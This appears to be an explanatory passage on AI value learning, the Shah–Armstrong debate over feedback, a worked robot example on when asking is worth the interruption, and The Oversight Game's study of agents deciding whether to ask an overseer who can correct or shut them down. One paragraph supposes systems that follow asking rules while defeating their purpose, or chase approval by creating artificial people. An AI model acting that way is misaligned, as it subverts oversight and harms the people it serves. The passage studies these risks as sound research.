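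The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a related distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning tries to infer what people want well enough for a system to act on it indefinitely. Narrow value learning tries to infer the smaller goals people pursue to get what they want, such as keeping a rug clean. These goals change with circumstances, so a system that acted on them for decades would need continuing feedback.

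The scope of the values and the need for feedback are nevertheless separate questions, and a design can combine them in any way.

| | Acts alone after learning | Keeps getting feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a narrow goal | A robot that learns one delivery route and repeats it | A household robot that asks when the chores change |
| Learns values in general | A system that infers human values once and then maximises them | A system with a broad picture of human values that still accepts correction |

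The two kinds of learning are also hard to separate completely. A system that does not know what people ultimately use a resource for cannot judge how much they would value it in a new situation. Shah accepts that a narrow learner would have to know some general facts, such as that people do not want to die, but thinks it could use these facts without turning them into a complete reward function.

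### Does good feedback require shared values?

In Shah's proposal, a well-motivated system would ask people what they prefer and explain the options and their consequences. If the answer depended on how the question was worded, the system would ask how they wanted it worded. Stuart Armstrong objects that feedback works best when a system already shares our values, and that each of these steps requires knowledge of what people care about. Asking "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a waste of time, but not if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. Interpreting the answers also requires the kind of normative assumptions that observation cannot supply.

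Armstrong also considers systems that are not well-motivated. A system that wanted to harm people would look for ways to follow the rules about asking while defeating their purpose, and one that cared only about approval could create vast numbers of artificial people to provide it.

Shah answers that people help one another without fully knowing each other's values. Alice could help Bob, or even an alien, if she wanted to, though she would make mistakes, probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubts that she could help a sufficiently strange alien without first understanding how its mind works. Shah agrees that she should learn this first, and be very cautious until she has.

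Both accept that a system does not need to know all human values in advance, only enough to work out the rest. They disagree about whether feedback can provide that starting point. The coffee example gives some support to each side. A robot that gives the rug a probability of 0 expects to gain nothing from asking about it, so it never asks. A robot that gives it a probability of 0.1 expects a true answer to be worth 0.2, which may be enough to justify the question. So to ask good questions, a system needs to know what might matter to people, which is much less than knowing how much each thing matters. Armstrong suggests using other methods to make the system well-motivated enough to ask good questions, then using the answers to improve its picture of what people want.

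### When to ask

People have limited time and patience, so a robot should ask only if the value of the answer exceeds the burden of the interruption. In the coffee example, a true answer is worth 2p if p is below 1/3 and 1 − p otherwise. If the burden on the owner is 0.3 per question, the robot should ask when p is between 0.15 and 0.70. After one demonstration, p is 0.73 and the answer is worth 0.27, so the robot should go round the rug without asking. If the answer would also tell the robot what to do on tomorrow's errand, it is worth 0.54 and the robot should ask today.

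A robot needs only a model of the human to infer a preference from an answer, but to decide whether to ask, it also needs to know what it will do next, how bad a mistake would be, how disruptive the question would be and whether anyone is there to respond. An answer that would teach the robot a great deal about a person may still not be worth asking for if it would not change what the robot does.

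Many methods for choosing questions consider only which question to ask, not whether the answer is worth interrupting the human. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes asking for the feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in possible error, whatever the answer. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) comes closer to the robot's practical problem, because its method chooses questions by how much they help find a good policy rather than trying to learn every part of the reward function equally well.

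Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study when an AI agent should ask a person, without inferring the person's preferences. They take an agent whose behaviour is already fixed and add a second system that decides, at each step, whether the agent should go ahead or ask. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. They chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the agent asks.

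Under certain conditions, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent provably cannot make the person worse off. The main condition is that a single function tracks how a change of policy by either the agent or the person affects that player's own reward. This holds automatically if both have the same reward. The conditions serve as instructions for designing the costs and penalties, and are not assumed to hold by themselves.

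In one simulation, the agent's usual route crossed lava that had appeared after its training. The overseer did not know where the agent was going and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent still learned to ask, and the overseer to oversee, only near the lava, and the agent reached its goal without touching it. In a more realistic test, two language models played the agent and the overseer on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and learned to reduce safety violations.

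The overseer in the lava simulation could help without knowing the agent's goal because the designers had already specified what counted as a violation. If the designers of the coffee robot had never thought of the rug, this method would not teach the robot to ask about it.
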